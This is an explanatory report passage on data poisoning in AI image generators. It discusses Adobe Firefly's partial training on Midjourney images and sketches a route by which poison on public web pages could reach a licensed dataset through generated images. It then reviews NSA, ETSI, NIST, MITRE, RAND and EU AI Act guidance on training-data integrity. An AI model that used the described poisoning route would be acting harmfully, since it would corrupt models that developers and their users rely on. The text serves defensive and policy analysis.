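Adobe required contributors to label AI-generated work but not to name the generator, MarketBeat reports. Adobe therefore had a record of who supplied each picture and whether AI had made it, but not necessarily of which model was used, so the number of Midjourney images is hard to establish. The "thousands" in the headline of Tom's Guide's *Adobe Firefly used thousands of Midjourney images in training* may be much too low. If Firefly's training set had 100 million images, an AI-generated share of 5 per cent would be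 5 million, though other generators made some of them.

Shibu reports in *Adobe's Firefly Image Generator Was Partially Trained on AI Images From Midjourney* that Adobe also paid bonuses to people whose stock images it used for training, including those who had submitted AI-generated images. The payments gave Adobe a direct relationship with its contributors, but not with the people whose web pictures had trained Midjourney.

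A web publisher's poison could reach a licensed dataset by this route without the publisher opening an account there. A generator would first have to learn the poison from scraped data and reproduce it in its pictures, and a contributor would then have to upload those pictures. Jang and colleagues showed that logos can spread from one model to another in this way. The reports about Firefly give no indication that the AI-generated images were poisoned or damaged the model, but they show that a developer can know who supplied an image, hold a licence for it, and still depend indirectly on strangers' web pages.

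A company that wants licensing to limit this risk has to ask how each image was made as well as who owns it. It could exclude AI-generated images or accept them only from named generators, but either rule depends partly on contributors telling the truth.

### What official documents ask for

The main official documents agree that developers should restrict access to training data, record where it came from and check that it hasn't changed. These documents are expert guidance, and neither NSA nor ETSI gives a figure for how much these controls reduce poisoning.

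NSA's document is the most specific about poisoned images, but much of this part isn't independent evidence, because NSA takes its main figures for expired domains and Wikipedia edits, and most of its remedies, from Carlini and colleagues. NSA writes that attackers could poison "as much as 6.5%" of Wikipedia, but the researchers meant that figure as a deliberately low estimate. The advice on signatures and append-only storage draws on general security practice. NSA adds one useful recommendation, that dataset maintainers periodically download their own images again and remove or review any that have changed.

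The NSA wrote the document mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, including defence companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. CISA's announcement, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), encourages these organisations to review the guidance but doesn't require anyone to follow it. Developers of public image generators can also use the advice.

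*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report for the US standards agency NIST, defines common terms for attacks on AI, including poisoning, and classifies them. NIST describes the report as voluntary guidance on identifying and managing the risks.

MITRE's catalogue covers access much more briefly. It recommends limiting training data to approved users, verifying files with cryptographic checksums and keeping a complete record of changes to each dataset. These measures are sensible, but a developer still has to decide which users to approve and whether they need write access or only read access. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* even lists restricted entry to rooms with sensitive data as a defence against poisoning. That could stop an intruder from tampering with a company's machines, but it would not stop someone from posting poisoned images online.

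ETSI adopted its standard on 8 December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it. The standard requires ("shall") developers to document where public training data came from, but only recommends ("should") recording the exact address and time. It also requires tools for version control, but only recommends the ability to restore a known good state. An organisation could therefore meet the requirements without keeping the details it would need to trace one poisoned picture.

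The ETSI standard also gives duties to "data custodians", the people or organisations that control data permissions and integrity. A custodian could be the maintainer of an image dataset or a team inside a company. But the standard isn't meant for academics who build AI systems only for research, and academic groups have made several of the datasets that commercial developers use. It also gives developers no power over web page owners who haven't agreed to follow it.

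The EU's AI Act is binding law, but its two articles most relevant to training data apply to high-risk systems, such as some used in recruitment or medical devices. Article 10 requires providers of these systems to manage the quality of the training data, including its origin. Article 15 requires suitable cybersecurity and lists data poisoning among the attacks that providers must address where appropriate. Neither article requires a particular system of write permissions.

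A general-purpose image generator isn't normally a high-risk system. The articles could matter if a company used generated images to train a high-risk system, because the company would then be responsible for that system's training data. Those duties don't apply yet, because the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force in July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.
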